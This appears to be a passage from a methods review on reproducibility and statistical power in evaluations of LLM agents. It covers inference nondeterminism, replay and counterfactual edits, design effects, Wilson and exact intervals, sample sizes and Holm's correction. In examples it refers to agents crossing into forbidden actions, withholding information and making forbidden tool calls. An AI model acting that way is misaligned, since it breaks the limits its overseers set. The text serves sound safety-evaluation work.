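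Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by an AI company, explains how this happens. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first calculation, rounding wipes out the 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the batch size. A user's scores can therefore shift slightly with the number of other people using the service. If two tokens are nearly tied, a slight shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply continues from a different token.

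A model server would repeat its outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls that set, so the same request can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines disputes the common explanation that this variation comes from processors finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, since the same multiplication, repeated on the same chip with the same batch, gives exactly the same result.

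To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time a server needed for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Researchers who run an open model themselves can choose the slower calculation, but users of a hosted model can do so only if the provider offers it.

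Newer measurements support this explanation. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models on their own machine at temperature 0, making 20 identical calls for each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting. When the machine handled one request at a time, the 20 replies were identical in every combination. When it handled other requests at the same time, 4 of the 12 combinations produced differing replies.

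One successful check doesn't guarantee repeatable results in a whole experiment. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested greedy decoding on one simple task and found identical output, but in its main experiment only 100 of 180 pairs of runs with identical prompts had identical output. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated itself perfectly on one set of prompts but gave six different outputs in 50 runs on another. A useful check needs many of the experiment's own prompts, sent under the same server conditions.

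### When different words lead to different actions

Much of this variation is harmless. Haiku's six outputs differed in details such as variable names and spacing, but the outcome under study was the same in all six. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that the text of 1 to 7 per cent of replies differed under greedy decoding, but a model judge treated replies as equivalent more than 99 per cent of the time. In *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory for agents, scores from six runs with GPT-4o-mini differed by at most 0.84 percentage points, or 13 of 1,540 questions.

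Small differences are riskier in agent tasks because each reply becomes part of later prompts. Some of the mismatched pairs in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate* took different routes to the same tools, and in others one agent failed to format its tool call correctly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran episodes with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had left the original path, so the researchers could no longer compare those calls with the first run. In a team, a changed word also enters the other agents' prompts. Suppose two agents make 20 calls each, and every call has an independent 98 per cent chance of repeating the original action. The chance that the whole episode repeats is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent.

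The effect is largest when an agent is close to a tie between two actions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary between identical calls, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A site manager that almost always sends the gate code will probably send it however busy the server is, but one that is about equally likely to send it or refuse may do either, even at temperature 0. Experimenters often create such near-ties on purpose, because a failure that occurs in only some episodes is the easiest to study.

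The final score may not show any of this. Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran 50 tasks five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. The benchmark still gave all five runs the same failing mark in 22 of the 43. These are small models and the rates may not apply to stronger ones, but the same problem can arise with any benchmark that scores only the outcome. Researchers have to compare the actions to find out whether a run has repeated.

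### Miller's case against lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature looks like an easy way to reduce noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. Let x be the model's probability of success on a task, which varies from task to task. With n tasks and one attempt at each, the variance of the average score is

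(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]) / n.

The first term is the variation between tasks, and the second is the variation due to chance within each task. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which add up to 1/4.

Suppose that each task requires a one-word answer, true or false. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, so any x above 0.5 becomes 1 and any x below 0.5 becomes 0. The variance from luck falls to zero, but the variance between tasks triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, because half of the tasks now score 1 and the rest score 0. With one attempt per task, the total variance is still 1/4.

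Temperature 0 also prevents the experimenter from reducing the total by repeating tasks. At the original temperature, K attempts at each task would shrink the luck term to 1/(6K), so the total would approach 1/12 as K grows. At temperature 0, more attempts repeat the same answers, so the total stays at 1/4.

Rounding can also bias the average. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the true average is 2/3. At temperature 0, three-quarters of the tasks round up to 1, so the score is 3/4.

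This matters most for rare failures. Suppose the site manager refuses to send the code in 5 per cent of episodes on every seed. If refusing is a single choice between two words, it will never happen at temperature 0, and the experimenter will report a failure rate of zero. Real agents make many choices in each episode, so temperature 0 won't always hide a rare failure completely, but it still can. Kanchi ran the factorial experiment at temperature 0, so the 624 episodes without a crossing are weaker evidence than they seem about agents at higher temperatures, which may occasionally take a less likely action. Some newer models don't let experimenters set the temperature.

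### Freezing a run and changing its history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring a run and changing only the suspected event, which depends on replay. They call this test an executed counterfactual, and they want every claim that an agent failed because of something in its history to be supported by one.

The experimenter stops the episode at some step and saves its executable state, which includes both the environment's state, such as files and queues, and the running program's state, including its random numbers. The experimenter then edits only the history the agent sees, lets the same agent continue from the saved state, and compares the result with continuations under the original history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of edit, shown here for the gate-code task.

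| Edit | What the experimenter changes | Example | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | Corrects earlier errors | The dispatcher's vague request becomes a clear one | Whether the earlier error causes the later failure |
| Swapped source | Attributes the same words to someone else | The request comes from the user | Whether the sender matters |
| Length-matched placebo | Substitutes neutral text with the same number of turns and tokens | The agents discuss the weather | Whether a long history is enough to cause the failure |
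| Injected error | Adds an error to a sound history | The site manager's earlier message contains a wrong code | Whether the error is enough to cause the failure |

Earlier studies that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review show how large these effects can be. *The Self-Correction Illusion* took wrong claims that a model had made in its own reasoning and attributed them, word for word, to a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In *The Memory Curse*, models played 80 rounds of a game that tests cooperation. When the experimenters replaced most of the record with invented cooperative rounds, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent. The new record was as long as the old one, so length alone can't have caused the low cooperation. But the invented rounds also gave the model an example of cooperation, so they weren't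 a neutral placebo.

Editing the history doesn't undo what an error did to the environment. Suppose the dispatcher entered a wrong code and the order form locked. If the experimenter deletes the mistake from the history but leaves the form locked, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen, and the test measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the experimenter has to restart from a point before the form locked. In a team, each agent also has its own copy of the conversation. If the experimenter repairs a request in the site manager's history but not in the dispatcher's, the two agents will have different records of the same request.

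The method can work with hosted models even though their replies vary. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records every model reply. A program can feed those replies back to the environment up to the chosen step, then call the model again. After that step the replies may differ by chance, so the experimenter needs many continuations of each history. For example, if 30 of 50 continuations failed with the original history and 10 of 50 failed with the repaired one, that would be good evidence that the error mattered.

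Exact replay is harder with a hosted model than with one on a server the researchers control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are too few to estimate how often replies differ, but they show that the seed didn't guarantee identical replies on that service.

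### Restored copies that agree and are still wrong

The result of an executed counterfactual also depends on whether the saved state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to measure this by continuing a restored copy with the original history and checking how often it matches the live run. They found no earlier study that reported this match rate, although *Causal Agent Replay* proposes a similar measure.

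They tested their own method for saving and restoring states in an environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random. A script took every action, so no language model could add variation. They froze 24 states, restored each from its saved copy and let the script continue. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that differed, at two rates of tool failure.

| Comparison | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
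|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and a copy with the random stream's position also restored | 0 | 0 |
| Final score, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

A seed produces a fixed stream of random numbers, and the environment uses the next number whenever it has to decide whether a tool call fails. The live run had already used some of the stream by the time of the freeze, but the saved copies did not record how much. A restored copy with the same seed therefore started the stream again from the beginning.

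Suppose the stream is 0.62, 0.03, 0.48, 0.91, 0.17, 0.02, and a call fails if its number is below 0.05. The live run makes three calls before the freeze, so it has used the first three numbers.

| Call after the freeze | Live run | Every restored copy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91, works | 0.62, works |
| Second | 0.17, works | 0.03, fails |
| Third | 0.02, fails | 0.48, works |

The copies agree because they share the same wrong starting point, so comparing them with one another cannot reveal the error. They departed from the live run in 38 and 83 per cent of states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have expected 45 and 84 per cent from unrelated random numbers, so sharing the seed had little effect.

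Comparing fingerprints of the saved states didn't help either, because a fingerprint covers only what is in the saved copy. It detected all 45 changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp made to single fields as a test, but it couldn't detect the missing position. They found a different problem in AppWorld, another environment, where the running program silently kept using old data from its memory after they restored its files. They found these errors only because they compared the restored environment with an independent reference.

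The problem didn't show in the final score because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded, up to ten times. A failure in a different place changed the sequence of calls but not the answer, which was all the score depended on. An experimenter who compared only scores would have reported perfect replay. Nobody has measured how much such differences affect language models, which may give up or change plans after an error. When a task has a deadline, as Kanchi's pipeline task does, one extra retry could also decide whether an agent finishes in time.

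A shared random stream can also spoil comparisons between conditions. If an agent makes one extra tool call in one condition, all later random numbers shift by one place, and the same events no longer get the same numbers in both conditions, despite the shared seed. Programmers can avoid this by calculating each random number from the seed, the round and the event, so that an extra call doesn't change the other numbers.

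### What to record

*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) is a good example of how to record versions. It lists the model name the researchers requested, the name the provider returned, the server address, the time of the calls and every setting they sent. It marks default settings the provider doesn't disclose as "unknown". The record should also include the versions of the environment, the analysis code and the programming language.

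Providers can silently update a model without changing its name, so *Belief-State Engine* (2026) ran the methods under comparison on the same day. Alternating between conditions is safer still. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found signs that the variation left at temperature 0 affects whole groups of replies in a session, so a change on the server could look like an effect of the condition if an experimenter runs all of one condition before starting the other.

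The other records depend on what a later researcher would need to rebuild the episode:

- **Prompts:** the complete text sent in every call, including messages from other agents, because a template doesn't show what an agent actually read.
- **Seeds:** the environment's seed, the position of its random stream at each saved state, and any seed sent to the model. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, the seeds sent to the models had no effect at temperature 0 and served only to label the runs.
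- **Turn order:** the order in which agents and tasks actually ran. The standard program for Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test environment runs several tasks at once from one random stream, so their timing can change which calls fail.
- **Full logs:** every message and tool call, with its result. *MasDrift* (2026) counts a forbidden call as an attempt even if it has no effect, and as executed only if the system neither blocked it nor returned an error. A log without the result can't support that distinction.
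- **Failed attempts:** crashes, timeouts, empty replies and retries, each kept as a separate entry. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to count the states they tried and failed to restore, since leaving those out would make a replay method look more reliable than it is.

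## How many runs a claim about one condition needs

A complete log makes it easy to overcount the evidence. Suppose an experimenter runs 50 episodes with ten agents each and records whether each agent withholds information from the others. The log contains 500 decisions, but the agents in an episode read one another's messages. If one agent refuses to share and the other nine copy it, the log contains ten refusals but only one independent decision.

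When agents can pass a failure to one another, each episode counts as one independent observation, so the episode is the unit of analysis. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent "pseudoreplication". In its example, a simulated network sends a million data packets in one run, which gives the engineer one experimental unit observed a million times. The safe remedy is to reduce each run to one number and calculate the error bar from those numbers. Kanchi does this by counting each episode with at least one crossing once, however many crossings it contains.

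### What 500 decisions are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of collecting observations in groups. The design effect, which Leslie Kish described in 1965, is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

deff = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of observations in each group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If agents in the same episode are no more alike than agents in different episodes, ρ is 0. If all agents in an episode always do the same thing, ρ is 1. With ten agents per episode and ρ = 0.5, the 500 decisions are worth

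500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 500 / 5.5 ≈ 91

independent ones. An analyst who used 500 would draw error bars that should be 2.3 times as long. Adding agents barely helps, because with 100 agents in each of the 50 episodes the 5,000 decisions would be worth only 99.

Whether an analysis counts agents or groups can change its conclusion. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put copies of one model in groups of eight and measured how much their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed. In one comparison, eight groups had private instructions and 30 rounds of conversation, and three groups had neither. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions had no effect. In one of the two scenarios, the p-value was 0.002 when the analysis counted agents and 0.055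 when it counted groups.

The paper's main result only weakly supports its title. Agents that had talked changed their answers more than agents with the same instructions that had not talked. But a shift that affects every group equally doesn't make the agents within a group more alike, so it doesn't measure ρ. Agents that wrote alone for the same number of calls also showed about three-quarters of the shift, and the remainder could be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39 in the two scenarios). The better reason to count groups is that their members share a history.

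### New seeds or more repeats

Repeated runs of one seed also form a group. Kanchi notes that a model at temperature 0 is nearly deterministic within a seed, so the variation between episodes comes from the seeds. If every run of a seed gives the same result, ρ is 1 and ten runs of that seed provide no more information than one.

Repeats add more information at higher temperatures, but still less than new seeds do. In the earlier example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across seeds, one-third of the variance lies between seeds, so ρ is 1/3. The table gives the standard error of the success rate (the typical size of its sampling error) for 100 episodes.

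| How the 100 episodes are divided | Original temperature | Temperature 0, perfect repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds, one run each | 5 points | 5 points |
| 10 seeds, ten runs each | 10 points | 16 points |

Real agents rarely behave identically when a run is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open coding models on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of 12 configurations. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation of the score between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, so repeating a seed gives some information. But for a fixed number of episodes, using new seeds always works at least as well, because it averages out the differences between seeds as well as the random variation within each.

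New seeds help only if they create different situations. If the seed changes only the digits of the gate code, the site manager may behave identically in every episode. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with maths problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. There ρ was 0.74, so by the design effect the 100 variants gave about as much information as 13 independent problems.

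The correlation can also be small. Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04 for SWE-bench tasks from the same code repository. Experimenters therefore need to estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results, because a concentrated experiment may not provide enough data to estimate it afterwards. A common remedy is to resample whole groups, but the resulting intervals contained the true score only 53 per cent of the time with tasks from two repositories, and never with tasks from one. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a minimum of roughly 50 groups for standard corrections. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time does so 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

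### Three intervals for one rate

Suppose k of n independent episodes show the failure, so that the observed rate is p̂ = k/n. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that should contain the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The best-known procedure assumes that the error in p̂ follows a normal distribution:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96.

This formula estimates the error from the observed rate, which fails when p̂ is 0 or 1, because the square root is then zero. The Wilson interval instead asks which true rates lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, calculating the standard error from each candidate rate. The answer is

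[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures have that probability. The table compares the three intervals, in per cent.

| Episodes with the failure | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
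|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 27.8 | 0 to 30.8 |
| 0 of 52 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 6.9 | 0 to 6.8 |
| 6 of 52 | 2.9 to 20.2 | 5.4 to 23.0 | 4.4 to 23.4 |
| 52 of 52 | 100 to 100 | 93.1 to 100 | 93.2 to 100 |

If ten episodes produce no failures, the normal approximation gives a confidence interval of zero width around a failure rate of zero, as if the failure could never happen. This problem is common in isolating environments, where the control condition ideally produces no failures.

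### What a clean record rules out

After no failures, the experimenter usually wants only an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95 per cent bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is about 26 per cent for 0 of 10 and 5.6 per cent for 0 of 52. It is lower than the exact limit in the table because it puts the whole 5 per cent risk of error on one side. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. An experimenter needs 59 clean episodes to bound the rate below 5 per cent and 299 to bound it below 1 per cent. The bound is approximately 3/n.

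The 12 cells in Kanchi's experiment reused the same 52 seeds, so its 624 clean episodes aren't independent. If the seed is the unit, 52 clean seeds are consistent with a crossing somewhere in the 12 cells on up to 5.6 per cent of seeds. Treating all 624 episodes as independent would give a much lower bound, of about 0.5 per cent, but that would be right only if the seed had no influence on whether an agent crossed.

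Showing that a rate is below some limit is easier than showing that it has improved. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand from 1983 and asks how far a clean record should shift someone's belief from a higher rate to one half as large. The measure is the likelihood ratio,

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

which compares how probable the clean record is under each rate. At 1 per cent against 0.5 per cent, 138 clean trials halve the odds in favour of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. At 0.1 per cent against 0.05 per cent, even 520 clean trials only reduce the odds to 77 per cent of what they were. A developer with a rare failure therefore can't show that a new model has halved it by running a few hundred clean episodes.

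All of these calculations require a known number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these numbers can be used directly as the number of independent trials. A rate reported as 0 per cent without a count could mean 0 of 10, or 4 of 1,000 after rounding.

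### How many episodes a comparison needs

Planning a comparison requires three choices. The significance level is the accepted chance of a false alarm when the conditions don't differ, usually 5 per cent. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80 per cent. The experimenter also has to name the smallest difference worth detecting. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of episodes per cell is then approximately

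n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

At 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85. Suppose one instruction makes the site manager refuse in 10 per cent of episodes and another in 30 per cent. The calculation is

7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.2² ≈ 59 episodes per cell.

For 50 against 60 per cent, it is

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1² ≈ 385 episodes per cell.

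Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. Rare failures need especially many episodes. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 episodes per cell, even though the rate has doubled. If each episode contributes several decisions, n is the number of independent decisions needed, and the experimenter has to multiply it by the design effect.

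Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, is more cautious than this formula and needs about 70 episodes per cell in the first example. It asks how often chance alone would divide the failures so unevenly between the two cells. Take GLM-5 in Kanchi's experiment, which crossed in 6 of 52 episodes under competition and in none of 52 without it, when the prompt listed the action but not its payoff. If six crossings fell at random among the 104 episodes, all six would land in the competitive cell with probability

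C(52, 6) / C(104, 6) = 0.0134,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction gives p = 0.027. Five crossings against none would have given 0.057, so six is the smallest count that a cell of this size can distinguish from zero at the 5 per cent level. An agent with a true rate of 15 per cent would produce six or more about 81 per cent of the time. With 52 episodes per cell, then, a single comparison can detect a rise from 0 to about 15 per cent but will often miss a smaller one.

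### Why an interaction costs four times as much

The most interesting claim in a factorial experiment is often about an interaction, such as whether competition has more effect when the prompt states the payoff. Estimating it requires two differences and then the difference between them:

(p₁₁ − p₁₀) − (p₀₁ − p₀₀).

If the outcome has variance σ² in every cell and each cell has n episodes, a simple contrast between two cells has variance 2σ²/n. The interaction involves four cells, so its variance is 4σ²/n. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the contrast takes twice as many episodes per cell and, because there are twice as many cells, four times as many in total. If a contrast needs 59 episodes in each of two cells (118 in total), an interaction of the same size needs 118 in each of four (472 in total). If the interaction is half as large as the contrast, it needs 16 times the contrast's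 total.

In Kanchi, 52 episodes per cell were enough because the interactions were very large. With the action listed, DeepSeek V3.2's excess of 39 episodes is 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. GLM-5's excess of 12 episodes is 23 points, with a margin of about 16. GLM-5's margin is too small because two of its four cells had no crossings, and the normal formula gives those cells zero uncertainty.

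### Running both conditions on the same seeds

Using the same seeds in both conditions, as Kanchi did, can also make a comparison more precise. Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question, because part of the variation then cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If runs are paired by seed and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent takes about 193 seeds instead of 385. Pairing does not reduce the number of seeds needed if the seed has no influence on the outcome, because the correlation is then zero.

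For yes-or-no outcomes, the paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the seeds where the two conditions gave different results. If the condition made no difference, each of these seeds would be equally likely to go either way. All six of GLM-5's crossings fell on seeds where the other cell had none, so the two-sided probability is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.031. This is no improvement on Fisher's 0.027, because when one cell has no failures, there is no shared variation for pairing to remove. Pairing would help more with a failure that already occurs in half of the episodes and depends heavily on the starting position.

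### Nine comparisons and one borderline result

If an experimenter makes nine independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level and none reflects a real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37 per cent (1 − 0.95⁹). Holm's correction brings that chance back to 5 per cent or less. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the experimenter raises it to match.

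Kanchi's nine comparisons include competition and payoff for each of the three models in the factorial. The GLM-5 result under competition had the second-largest p-value, so Holm's method doubled it from 0.027 to 0.054. The largest, for DeepSeek under competition (three crossings against none), stayed at 0.24. Making fewer comparisons might not have brought the GLM-5 result below 0.05. If Kanchi had tested only competition, once for each model, the GLM-5 p-value would still have been the second-largest and would still have doubled.

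The evidence about GLM-5 is hardly different whether the p-value is 0.027 or 0.054. Either way, GLM-5 crossed in about 12 per cent of episodes, with an interval from roughly 5 to 23 per cent, and the comparison with zero is best described as suggestive. Another run with fresh seeds would be more useful than arguing about which side of 0.05 the result falls on.

*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how well models adapt to a user's state, handled a similar count sensibly. The models it tested failed a safety check in 6 of 72 cases when a program selected the policy for them and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.116, which Holm's correction raised to 0.579. The paper reports the imbalance as a hypothesis for later work and does not claim that the program harmed safety.

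Rankings also involve many pairwise comparisons, 36 for nine models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant at the 5 per cent level. A paired test might have separated more of the models, but it requires scores for individual questions, which were not public.

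### When there are only five runs

Some outcomes are averages, not rates, such as the number of tasks that a team finishes. With a handful of runs, the spread between runs is itself uncertain, so the interval needs a larger multiplier from the t distribution:

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the run results. For five runs, t is 2.78. Using 1.96 instead gives an interval that is labelled 95 per cent but covers the true mean only about 88 per cent of the time. If Yadav and colleagues used 1.96 for the five runs behind o3-mini's baseline margin of 17.3 tasks, the correct margin would be 24.5.

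Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of a difference, because they can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear. The margin for the difference between two independent averages is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Claude Sonnet 4's drop of 19.8 tasks without the revenue board, the margin is √(9.6² + 21.9²), or 23.9, which is larger than the drop.

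Permutation tests don't rely on the t distribution, but the number of runs still limits how small their p-values can be. They compare the observed difference with the differences produced by every possible way of assigning the runs to the two conditions. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. A two-sided test counts both the most extreme assignment and its mirror image, so its p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. Zheng and colleagues faced this limit when they compared three runs with the agents' memory module to three without it, and they called the result exploratory. With four runs per condition, the minimum would have been 0.029.

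The number of runs needed also depends on what stays fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified takes nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. They assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the middle of what they observed. Each run covers the same 500 problems, so even 36 runs only establish which agent is better on those problems. Bjarnason and colleagues also say that two runs are enough to detect a five-point improvement, but this holds only if the standard deviation is known beforehand. If it has to be estimated from two runs per agent, the t multiplier is 4.30.

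### Miller's error bars and the objection from small samples

Miller's paper treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score then estimates an underlying ability, with an error that depends on the number of questions. Miller recommends reporting a standard error based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. When questions come in related groups, the standard error should account for the grouping. Doing so tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage.

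The other recommendations are to analyse paired differences, do a power calculation before starting, and reduce random variation by sampling several answers to each question or by reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. The last method suits a one-word answer but not an agent that makes dozens of choices. Sampling more answers helps only up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5, but unlimited answers would only lower it to 6.6. In another example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions.

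Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many evaluations are too small to rely on the central limit theorem. They simulated evaluations with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 independent questions, normal intervals labelled 95 per cent contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data, were also unreliable. When questions came in groups, neither the ordinary nor the group-adjusted standard error gave accurate intervals for small samples.

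For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. The Bayesian method starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the data. After k failures in n episodes, this gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For 0 failures in 52 episodes, the central 95 per cent of that distribution runs from 0.05 to 6.7 per cent. The lower limit is above zero because the starting assumption gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so it is not evidence that the failure sometimes happens.

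The main simulations drew the true scores uniformly between 0 and 1, which favours the Bayesian method because it assumes the same distribution. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. They agree that normal intervals work when their assumptions hold, but decline to name a sample size at which that begins. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and don't require anyone to decide whether a sample is large enough.

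The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests, since Miller also assumes a large number of questions. Most of Miller's examples have thousands, though one has 164. For an isolating environment with 50 episodes per cell and several cells at zero, the objection is decisive, and the normal interval should not be used. Miller's advice on grouping, pairing and power still applies with the Wilson interval, because that interval also assumes independent episodes.

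### What researchers currently do

Bjarnason and colleagues write that most papers on agents run each task once and report the share solved. In their data, a single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points within one configuration. Simulations of agent societies have a harder problem, because one run is expensive and contains many agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) mostly used one simulation per condition and obtained its intervals by resampling agents. This measures how much agents differ within that simulation, but comparing conditions requires knowing how much another simulation would differ, which resampling agents can't show. Where the study repeated its simulations, it resampled whole runs first and then agents within them.

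*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises reliance on single runs and uses 30 runs of a simulated online forum, each with its own seed. It calculates its intervals with the run as the unit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further and lists the unit for every measurement. It counts several outputs from one prompt as one cluster, because treating every row as independent would have inflated one sample size more than a hundredfold. The paper notes that this error is hard to spot because the estimate stays the same and only the interval shrinks.

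Software makes the calculations easy. Chandrahas's library takes a table with one row per item, computes Wilson intervals, runs paired tests, applies Holm's correction and resamples by group. It can't detect whether the rows are independent, so the experimenter has to supply the right grouping.

### Deciding before the data arrive

Every formula so far assumes that the results did not influence the analysis. If an experimenter runs the test five times, at equal intervals through the planned episodes, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. Reporting only the most striking of several outcomes has a similar effect, and Holm's correction can account for it only if the analyst also counts the unreported outcomes.

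Preregistration means writing down the plan, with a date that outsiders can check, before collecting the data. Kaur compares AI safety testing with early drug trials, in which researchers took the absence of side effects in small samples as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine came to require preregistered trials with enough statistical power. Preregistration is still only partial in agent research. Kanchi preregistered some parts of the study. Zheng and colleagues state that they chose their main outcome in the manuscript without registering it elsewhere, although they fixed the design of the writing-alone condition before examining its results.

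The plan should first fix the sample size, using a pilot to estimate the failure rate and ρ. The pilot must use different scenarios from the main experiment, which takes care to check. Qiu's first analysis separated pilot from test templates within each difficulty level, but most of the original questions behind the pilot templates reappeared in the test set at another level. Reusing a pilot scenario with new seeds can cause the same overlap.

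Exclusions need equal care, because crashes and empty replies are common. Kanchi's rule was to count a crashed episode as a crossing if the agent had already crossed, and to rerun the other crashed episodes. This gives some seeds a second chance to produce a crossing, so it can raise the crossing rate slightly. Rerunning every crashed episode would not bias the rate if crashes were unrelated to the agents' behaviour, but it would if longer episodes were more likely both to crash and to contain a crossing. Either rule is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing which one gives the better result.

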